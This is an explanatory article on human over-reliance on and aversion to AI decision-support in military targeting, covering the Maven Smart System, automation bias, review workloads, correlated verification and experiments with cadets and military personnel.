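# Over-reliance on AI systems in military and security decision-making

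## What counts as relying too much on a military AI system?

Armed forces and intelligence services use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets in drone video and satellite images, sort intelligence, advise commanders and guide weapons. People rely too much on such a system when they act on its output with less checking than its error rate and the stakes justify. The result can be a strike on the wrong building, the loss of a friendly aircraft or a false claim in an intelligence report. The opposite error can also get people killed, such as when a commander rejects a correct warning or insists on human analysis that is slower and less accurate than the software.

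The problem is older than current AI. In the 1980s the US military fielded two air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, with rule-based software that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that function on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, count both as early military AI. Newer software learns patterns from large amounts of data instead of following hand-written rules, and militaries use it well beyond air defence, on satellite images, intercepted communications, location data and written reports.

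### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is the belief that a system will do its job, while reliance is acting on its output. The two usually go together, but either can occur without the other. A ship's officer may doubt the software that tracks incoming missiles and still fire on its recommendation because there are eight seconds left and no other source of information. An intelligence analyst may trust an image-recognition tool and still look at every picture because standing orders require it.

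Suppose software labels a vehicle in a satellite image as a missile launcher, and an analyst forwards it for attack without opening a second image taken an hour later. The analyst has relied too much on the software, even if the vehicle turns out to be a launcher, because they skipped that check.

Calibrated reliance means relying on a system as much as its reliability in that situation warrants. Average performance is a poor guide to this. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, and worked with its developers to improve it. A calibrated user of such a tool relies on it in the conditions it handles well and checks its output more carefully in others.

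Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms, errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is following wrong advice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents and three people died; in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a human operator had confirmed the engagement. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an analyst watching drone video overlooks a convoy that the software left unmarked. Even an officer without automation bias will over-rely on a system if headquarters allows one minute for a check that takes ten.

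Algorithm aversion is the reverse tendency: rejecting a system's advice even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. A clear example would be a commander who bans a detection tool after one embarrassing false alarm and goes back to analysts who make more mistakes. Real cases are less clear. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people, although its Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft gaining height. Kahn and colleagues present this as a bias against the automation. But they also say that the crew was fighting Iranian ships at the time and did not seem to recognise what the system was reporting, so the crew may have misread the display under stress rather than distrusted it.

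### The targeting cycle

Most of the debate about military AI concerns targeting, the process of deciding what to attack and with what. Military doctrines divide this process differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. In practice, the phases overlap and loop back. Dividing the process into six steps shows more clearly where a person might catch an error.

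The first step in targeting is nomination. An analyst, or software scanning a drone feed, might propose a truck parked beside a warehouse as a target. Computer-vision models already pick out vehicles and ships at this step, and other programs propose individuals because their daily movements resemble those of existing suspects.

Other analysts then check whether the truck is labelled correctly, whether it is still there and who lives nearby. AI helps them by putting radar data, intercepts and earlier images on one screen. But if the nomination and the evidence for it come from the same data, the check may repeat any error in the nomination.

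Legal review assesses whether the attack would be lawful. According to slides by Heintschel von Heinegg, a professor of law, the attacker must take all feasible measures to limit attacks to military objectives and to minimise collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so how much checking the law demands is open to argument. Software can provide estimates of collateral damage and maps of nearby infrastructure.

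A commander then approves or refuses the attack. By this point, software may have ranked the truck against other targets, suggested a weapon and sent the request up the chain of command. During the strike, AI can track the truck as it moves, or send the firing order to an artillery unit once a person has approved it. In the damage assessment that follows, analysts and image-processing software judge what the strike destroyed. Their judgment informs the next list of targets, so any mistake in it affects that list too.

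Doing all this by hand is slow. The standard US cycle for planned air attacks takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the flying day, including 24 hours for developing and nominating targets. Staffs have recently done most of that target work in spreadsheets and slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that mismatched versions of those files can lead to civilian deaths or fire on friendly troops. A single shared database would remove that source of human error, even without AI.

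### Advice, text and weapons

The AI in most of these steps is a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but formally leaves the decision to a person. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts such systems by what they do. Some describe (here are the vehicles in this image), some predict (this unit will probably move north) and some prescribe (strike this one first, with that weapon). Many do more than one of these. A user can check a description against the image, but a recommendation is harder to check because it rests on many earlier judgements that the user may never see.

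More recently, militaries have begun using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise reports, answer questions about the battlefield and draft plans. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition to destroy a given target. These models are trained on text, and their answers are fluent even when they are false. This makes their errors harder to spot than those of software that labels objects in images. An analyst can see from the image itself that a box has been drawn round the wrong truck, but has to go back to the source to discover that a sentence in a summary is wrong.

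An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines. It is used only in the strike phase, while decision support is used through nearly the whole cycle. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system hurts nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it. Checking a decision-support system's output can therefore prevent harm at the last moment, but most checking of an autonomous weapon has to happen before launch.

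The line between the two depends partly on which mode a system is in. In one mode, Patriot picks out threatening targets and a soldier must order each engagement, which is called having a human in the loop. In another, it fires on any threat that meets set parameters and the soldier can only watch and halt it, which is called having a human on the loop. An inattentive operator therefore holds up the attack in the first mode but lets it go ahead in the second.

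Giving a person authority over an AI system doesn't guarantee that they will think about its output. Nadibaidze and colleagues worry that people can become "rubber stamps", formally in charge but in practice approving whatever the system recommends. In 2003, Patriot crews were in the loop and still confirmed the system's wrong identifications.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known decision-support system the US military uses is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how it works. Maven gathers intelligence feeds on one map; the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in drone or satellite video with yellow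 boxes, and blue boxes outline no-strike zones. A user can confirm or correct a label, select a target, compare the available aircraft or launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all in one program. Language models let users ask questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). They work in every US combatant command and in the intelligence agencies, and NATO allies also use the platform. In October the Marine Corps told its units to give accounts to authorised personnel at every level (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief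 AI officer, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day.

Probasco found that roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history, and accounts of Maven often repeat the comparison. The result comes from the Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which range from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Later accounts disagree on the date, with Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco giving 2022 and CSIS giving the exercises of 2023–24.

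This finding concerns how few people can move targets through the cycle at a given pace. Probasco presents it as a gain in efficiency and gives no count of wrong targets for either team, so the comparison cannot show whether accuracy fell, held steady or improved. Practice targets also have no civilians living beside them. CSIS writes that Maven can speed decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" but gives no error rate. In 2024 Frank Whitworth, as director of the agency that ran Maven's image models, said they "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". That is the operator's own assessment, and it covers recognising objects, which is a narrower task than choosing the right ones to attack.

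The pace of decisions limits how long people can examine each one. Army leaders hope Maven will let firing units make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If a cell of 20 people made all of those decisions, with every member deciding full time, each decision would get 72 seconds.

### When a check is worth making

Whether 72 seconds is too little depends on what a longer look would achieve, and a simple calculation helps. Let p be the chance that the system's advice is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the harm of acting on wrong advice, and c the cost of checking, delay included. Acting without a check carries an expected harm of p × L. With a check, some errors still slip through, for an expected harm of p × (1 − d) × L, and there is c to pay as well. The check is worth making when the harm it prevents is greater than its cost:

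p × d × L > c

The figures below are illustrative. L and c share an arbitrary unit, and none of the numbers describes a real system.

| p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 1,000 | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 80% | 1,000 | 0.8 | 2 | No |
| 0.1% | 80% | 10,000 | 8 | 2 | Yes |

If the software becomes ten times more accurate, the check is no longer worth the time, but if the harm also becomes ten times greater, the check is worthwhile again. An operator who skips the check in the second row is therefore relying on the system sensibly, while one who skips it in the third is over-relying on it, even though the error rate is the same. Over-reliance depends on the stakes as well as on accuracy, so knowing that a system is right 99.9% of the time is not enough to decide how closely to check it.

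The same sum can show how much checking is enough. In the first row, one check leaves about 0.2% of decisions both wrong and uncaught. A second check, equally good and independent of the first, would prevent a further harm of 1.6 at a cost of 2, so one check is enough. If L were 10,000, the second check would prevent a harm of 16, so skipping it would be a mistake.

A check can also fail the test because d is too low. If the reviewer sees only the system's own evidence and has a minute to look at it, d might be 10% instead of 80%, and the benefit in the first row falls from 8 to 1. This does not justify acting without a check. The expected harm of acting is still 10, and the rule only compares checking with not checking, on the assumption that acting is worthwhile. The sensible response is to improve the check or to ask whether the attack is worth that risk.

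Delay can be the largest part of c. If a missile is seconds from a ship, pausing to verify may mean losing the ship. A strike on a warehouse that will still be standing next week can wait for another image.

Deciding whether to reject the advice altogether requires another comparison, between the system's error rate and that of the people who would replace it. If analysts working alone are wrong 3% of the time and the software 1%, discarding the software triples the expected harm, other things being equal. As examples of human error, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. In both comparisons, the value of p has to fit the case at hand. An error rate measured on tanks in open desert is little help in judging a truck beside a warehouse in a city.

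## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

The value of checking a system's advice depends partly on how likely that advice is to be wrong. People who review targets rarely know this probability, so they estimate it from experience. An analyst who checks 100 software labels against the original images and finds 99 correct has spent most of a shift confirming correct labels, and may reasonably check a little less the next day. Over-reliance begins when the analyst checks less than the error rate and the stakes justify, or keeps to the lighter routine after conditions have changed.

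Reviewers can approve a system's outputs without checking them out of habit, but also because they have too little time, because of how the software is laid out, or because of the orders they work under.

### How a good record discourages checking

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual explanation, which is that people look at information when they expect to learn enough from it to justify the effort. The more often an aid has been right, the less they expect to learn by checking it. Automation bias can therefore grow as accuracy improves, because people check less and accept the aid's rare errors along with its correct advice.

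Gegoff and colleagues' own experiment supports this only in part. They had 193 novices choose between two uncrewed vehicles in each of 120 simulated missions, with help from an aid that was right on either 65% or 90% of them. Users of the better aid trusted it more and reached correct decisions faster, but overall they were not significantly worse at rejecting bad advice. They were worse only if their display also showed how the aid had calculated its scores. With that display, people rejected 65% of the bad advice from the better aid and 76% from the weaker one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that users of the better aid read the extra detail less closely, but they did not track where anyone looked.

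A run of early successes may also make people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced radiologists' fell from 82% to 46%. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall was due to that early run.

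People also tend to check less when checking takes more effort. Older research tied automation bias to doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and found the bias in single tasks too, typically where the answer was complicated to verify. They linked it to mental load, but warned that few of the studies compared their results with a control group. In a newer experiment with 2,784 people, described by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Software designers can create this problem by accident. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, warns in *The Triage Trap* that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, approval becomes the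 default.

People who cannot do a full check often rely on shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy, and programmers assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests. An intelligence summary with six source references can look verified even if no one has opened the sources.

Even a reviewer who does look may miss an error because errors are rare. In visual search experiments, people who miss 10% of targets when targets are common can miss 30–40% when they are rare (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). Professional radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern. Wrong labels are similarly rare in a good targeting system. However, several of the studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss found the effect only when people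 learned after each attempt whether they had been right. Reviewers of air strikes may seldom learn this, so the effect could be weaker for them. But the lack of feedback is also harmful, because a reviewer who approves a wrong target and never learns of the mistake will count it as another success for the software.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the time lost to such misjudgements, using office work as the example. A reviewer who knows the software's true error rate spends less time checking as the software improves. Until the software is good enough not to check at all, improvements therefore make the work faster but leave the average number of missed errors per task unchanged. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a reviewer who believes the software is ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, but misses enough extra errors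 for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who believes it is ten times less accurate than it is loses only about seven minutes. The model measures the harm of an error in minutes, which is more suitable for a wrong figure in a briefing than for a strike on a house.

### More recommendations than minutes

Suppose software produces 1,000 target recommendations in a day. Verifying one properly takes 20 minutes, because the reviewer has to open the original imagery, look for a more recent picture and find out who lives nearby. Verifying all 1,000 takes about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, there are 50 errors, and a careful review that catches 80% of them misses 10.

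A cell with six reviewers has just under three minutes for each recommendation. If hurried review catches 20% of the 50 errors, 40 remain. The reviewers could instead verify 144 recommendations, the most they have time for, and approve the rest unread. They would then catch about six errors and leave 44, which is worse than hurriedly reviewing everything unless they can tell in advance which recommendations are most likely to be wrong.

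| Review of 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong | Reviewer hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 |
| Six reviewers verify 144 and pass the rest | 48 | 44 |
| Six reviewers skim all of them | 48 | 40 |
| Full verification | 333 | 10 |
| Full verification, then an independent second check | 653 | 2 |
| Full verification, then a second check of the same faulty data | 653 | up to 10 |

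All these figures are illustrative, but the two catch rates are consistent with each other. Lijo uses a rule from search theory, in which the chance of having found an error after t minutes is

d = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If 20 minutes of checking catches 80% of errors, κ is about 12.4 minutes, and a look of 2.8 minutes catches 20%. Real checking may be less forgiving than this smooth curve. If the only way to discover an error is a 15-minute phone call to another unit, three minutes of looking could catch nothing.

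The calculation also leaves out the valid targets that reviewers reject. If careful reviewers wrongly rejected 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, they would lose 19 valid targets while stopping 40 wrong ones. Most commanders would probably accept that trade for planned strikes on buildings, but might not when the targets are incoming missiles.

Better software does not solve the problem if the volume rises faster than the error rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose harmful approvals rise by half because applications triple while better screening only halves the error rate. With the same changes, the targeting cell receives 3,000 recommendations with a 2.5% error rate, which contain 75 errors instead of 50, and checking them all now takes 1,000 hours.

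The US campaign against Iran struck about 340 targets a day. Reviewing each one for twenty minutes would have taken 113 hours a day, or 14 shifts, which a large headquarters could staff. But this estimate leaves out the time spent considering nominations that were rejected, and we can't tell from the number of strikes how long anyone spent reviewing each target.

### A second check that repeats the first

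Adding a second reviewer seems an obvious safeguard. If each reviewer catches 80% of errors and they work independently, the second would reduce the 10 errors missed by the first to two.

Suppose, though, that all 10 errors involve buildings that have changed use since the target database was last updated. For example, a former barracks is now a clinic but is still listed as a barracks. The new reviewer checks the same entry, sees that it matches the recommendation and approves it. All 10 errors still go through, each with an extra signature, after another 320 hours of work. If only six errors came from the database and the other four from misread images, the extra check would catch about three of those four, leaving seven errors in total.

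Sharing a source does the most damage at this stage, because errors that survive one careful review tend to be those that the evidence could not reveal. Even a careful second review of the same evidence is unlikely to expose them, but a new photograph or a report from someone who recently walked past the building might.

Using one AI system to check another has the same problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how this can increase measured verification while making errors more correlated, if both systems fail in the same ways. Bengio and colleagues point out that separately developed models sometimes appear to process information in similar ways, so buying the two systems from different companies may not be enough.

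People also tend to treat agreement as evidence without asking where it came from. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from AI. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt correct advice overall, but 64.5% when one AI had confirmed their wrong answer. Quiz teams don't face the pressures of a targeting cell, but an analyst who already suspects a building has the same reason to stop looking when the software flags it.

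The number of programs in use is a poor guide to the number of independent sources. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the US military used for analysing data. Merging the programs doesn't necessarily merge the data behind them, but two analysts at different bases who look up the same building may be seeing a single entry on a shared map. To find out, they would need its provenance, the record of where the information came from, when someone collected it and how it has changed since.

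### Options the commander never sees

Software can also shape a decision by leaving things out. For example, it might find 40 possible targets in a district, rank them and display only the top one. The commander may examine that target thoroughly and be right to approve it as lawful and useful, without learning that a better target came second or that some evidence favoured waiting.

Talbert calls this the triage trap and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which commanders see several options but give too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, they see only that option. Telling commanders to be more sceptical helps with automation bias but does little about the triage trap, because someone shown a single option can only accept or refuse it.

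Talbert saw something similar while playing the enemy side in a training exercise. An AI system monitoring hotel cameras failed to recognise a person who left by a side exit wearing a simple disguise and keeping their head down. It then moved that camera down its list, below cameras with stronger matches. The analysts found the person only because data from another sensor suggested a departure and one of them rewound the footage. Talbert offers this as an illustration and does not claim that it shows how often this happens.

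Psychology helps explain why reviewers overlook options that an AI system leaves out. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and neglect what is absent. It also points to anchoring, in which later judgements stay close to the first suggestion. A reviewer can easily see the targets on a list but has to work to imagine what else should have been on it.

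Human staffs filter options too, and no commander has ever examined every piece of raw intelligence. But a commander can ask a staff officer what they discarded and why. Software creates a new problem only where nobody can get that explanation from it, or where decisions move too fast for anyone to ask.

### Skills that fade

A person who stops checking may eventually lose the ability to check. Bengio and colleagues report a clinical study in which doctors' unaided detection of tumours had fallen by about 6% three months after their workplace introduced AI support. Such evidence is still sparse and comes from medicine. If intelligence analysts similarly grew worse at reading radar images, they might fail to notice an absurd label, or struggle when an enemy jams the network and they have to read the images without AI.

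More reliable software could make the loss worse, because failures are when people learn most. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a model of this, which it credits to Singh and colleagues. People gain skill from cases that they work through themselves and in which the AI has failed, and lose it on cases that they leave to the AI. The share of cases they must work through to keep their skill constant is

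h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast unused skill decays. Suppose that φ is 20 times γ. With an AI that fails 10% of the time, people need to work through a third of the cases. If it fails only 1% of the time, they need to work through 83%, which would cancel most of the labour saving.

Those percentages depend heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from confirming a correct answer. An image analyst surely learns something that way. The effect weakens when the model includes this learning, but it disappears only if people learn as much from confirming a correct answer as from diagnosing a failure.

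### What the organisation asks for

A reviewer who approves a target after 20 seconds may be biased towards trusting the software, or may be following instructions. If a headquarters decides that a match between the software and one database counts as confirmation, it has set the level of trust for everyone, and an analyst who distrusts the system will approve the same targets as one who admires it. An experiment can separate the two causes by giving the same analysts 20 minutes and a guarantee that nobody will penalise them for rejecting a target. If they now find the errors, the time limit or the incentives explain why they missed them before. If they still don't check the evidence, individual bias is more likely, though they may also not know what the software is bad at.

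Amoroso and colleagues distinguish unavoidable time pressure, as when a missile will land within 30 minutes, from pressure that commanders create by demanding that people keep pace with the software. In the second case, the target may be a building that would still be there tomorrow, and a commander could allow more time for checking by accepting fewer strikes. Their main example is Gaza, where an anonymous Israeli source told journalists that targeting staff "are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Under such a rule, officers who spend more time checking targets score lower.

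Fear of blame is another reason people stop checking. Superiors can punish an officer for wrongly overriding the software, but an officer who follows bad advice can point to the software. Amoroso and colleagues also describe authority bias, which leads junior staff to copy the habits of their seniors. If the senior officer approves recommendations without checking them, a captain who asks questions slows the team down. Talbert considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

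Rewarding vigilance becomes harder as the software improves. A supervisor who sees only results can judge a reviewer only by the errors that get through. With 100 recommendations a day and an error rate of 5%, a reviewer who never checks will let through about five errors a day, and someone may soon notice. At 0.1%, the same reviewer lets through about one error every ten days, a record almost the same as a diligent reviewer's. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon formalised this as a contracting paradox, in which the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises their work in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) also treats incentives as a structural cause of over-reliance. Armed forces do not pay analysts by the error, but performance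 reports and promotions also create incentives.

Better incentives would still not give reviewers more time. A cell of six with 1,000 recommendations to review has 48 hours of labour a day if each member works eight hours, however much they want to do the job well.

### When less checking leaves room for judgement

The older way of working also has risks. The Vincennes shootdown and the Belgrade embassy bombing were both human errors, and tired people overlook things whether or not they use software.

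An aid can also prevent more errors than it causes. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students worked through simulated cases that each included one dangerous prescription. Without software alerts, they missed it in 49% of cases. They missed it in 8% when the alerts were correct, but in 78% when the software failed to flag it and raised a false alarm about a safe drug, even though the instructions had told them always to double-check. On those figures alone, the alerts would reduce missed dangers if they were right in more than about 41% of cases. That threshold is surely too low, since it ignores the safe drugs that students withheld after false alarms. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research suggesting that an aid may be worse than none if its reliability is below 70–75%. It also notes that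 people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect perfection and react strongly to the first mistake.

Human intervention can sometimes make a system less safe. During a catapult launch from a carrier, the flight computer of the US Navy's F/A-18 sets the aircraft's angle, and pilots are instructed in the flight manual not to touch the stick because correcting by hand makes a crash more likely. Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue that a person's presence in the loop can give false reassurance and may even add risk. Kahn hopes that AI will take over technical detail and free people for larger questions, such as whether an attack complies with the law. But the catapult is a favourable case for automation because launches are much alike and a failure is obvious within seconds.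 Attacking a city block is harder to automate safely because the block changes from month to month and the attackers may never learn that they were wrong.

Armed forces could measure whether AI frees time for judgement. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI-written draft. One checks it against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst looks better on time alone, so anyone claiming that AI saves time also needs to count the errors that analysts miss.

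A targeting cell could record how long reviewers spent on each recommendation before and after the software arrived, and whether they opened any evidence beyond what it displayed. A separate team could then audit a random sample of approvals and rejections without knowing the original decisions. If preparing each target takes an hour less and review takes no longer, the saved time has gone into producing more targets or cutting staff. If review takes longer but the audit finds as many errors as before, reviewers may be spending the extra time consulting the same outdated database.

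## Do soldiers over-trust AI when researchers test them?

Much of the research on why people stop checking comes from hospitals, offices and quizzes. Only a few experiments have used military tasks, and fewer still soldiers. Their results look contradictory. Students deciding whether a site held enemies or civilians usually changed their answer when a robot disagreed, although the robot was guessing. American cadets rarely followed wrong advice about aircraft. Israeli military personnel were more willing to approve a strike when relying on a human intelligence officer than when relying on an AI system. Australian trainee officers made much the same decisions regardless of what the AI labels on their screens showed.

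The soldiers in these tests did not trust AI blindly. But the tests were short, and participants did not have hundreds more targets waiting or a commander pressing them to work faster.

### Friend or enemy?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft from features such as wing and tail shape, some of which the researchers had hidden. After most answers, an adviser gave its own identification, and participants could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested or still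 in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured through quiz questions, exposure to the subject and experience with the technology. They estimated the rate at 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this pattern as the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, people who know a little about AI defer to it most because it impresses them and they don't know where it fails.

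The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it seems, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The share of changes that were for the better is a more direct measure. Among participants who had done badly in practice, it rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. The low rate of changes among people with the most AI background is also based on few participants, since three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index where the highest score was 0.86.

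Some of this deference was reasonable, because many participants had little reason to trust their own judgment. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Those who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

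Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect soldiers to do this task differently from the public, but they later tested that assumption. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, and compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they examined good and bad advice separately, using only the five easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer.

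| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

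The two sets of figures for wrong advice differ mainly because they count different rounds. The 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. Leaving those rounds out roughly doubles both rates. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model of 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes towards it. The margins of error are wide, at 4.4–12.1% for cadets and 15.0–21.3% for civilians, but they do not overlap. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

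The figures for rejected advice are harder to interpret because Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. A cadet who was right from the start and then heard the AI agree therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice. The totals support this reading. If about 258 of the 516 cadet rounds had correct advice, 229 rejections would mean that cadets refused nearly nine-tenths of it. Yet they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft unaided, so they must often have agreed with the AI already. Real algorithm aversion was probably much rarer than 44%, and these figures cannot show that it was more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues also warn that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

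They suggest that military training and education about AI made the cadets more discerning, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets' attitudes fit that account. They were more likely than the civilians to see benefits in AI, but they also worried more about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed.

Other differences between the groups could explain the result. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when many more people had seen chatbots make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time between the surveys matters little because the task does not depend on knowledge of technology. That may hold for skill at recognising aircraft, but attitudes to AI could still have changed. The civilians also came from nine countries, while the cadets came from one American academy, where 236 of the 529 students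 invited chose to complete the survey for a little course credit. Cadets were also much better at the task. The result held after an adjustment for practice scores, but those scores were based on only five pictures, which give a rough measure of skill or effort.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described their adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Relying on test records makes sense only when they are accurate, and an officer in the field usually cannot check them.

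The experiment tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. The adviser gave an answer whenever it was present, so the experiment could not test whether cadets would notice an aircraft the software had failed to mark. In the rounds without advice, cadets had no chance to reconsider.

### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to testing decisions to kill than the aircraft identification task did. The researchers rebuilt the interface of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

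*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, which is surprising given press reports that Israeli officers in Gaza approved AI-generated targets within seconds. Shereshevsky does not give the size of these effects and stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

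People can prefer human advice and still rely too much on AI. In an invented example, officers approve 90 of every 100 strikes that human analysts propose and 80 of every 100 that software proposes, and 30 proposals in each batch are mistaken. The officers favour the analysts, yet they approve at least 20 of the analysts' mistaken proposals and at least 10 of the software's. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to include recommendations they know are wrong and count how many the participants accept.

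The term "algorithm aversion" has the same problem. Extra caution about AI is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable as the people it is compared with, and the participants may have had good reason to doubt that. Asking for more evidence when many civilians could die is also appropriate, whether the proposal comes from software or a human analyst. An officer who examines the software's targets closely but approves a colleague's without question may still miss the colleague's mistakes.

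More detail made approval levels for AI and human proposals similar, but this was an improvement only if the proposals deserved approval. According to the abstract, explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations, which would be a benefit even if approvals had fallen.

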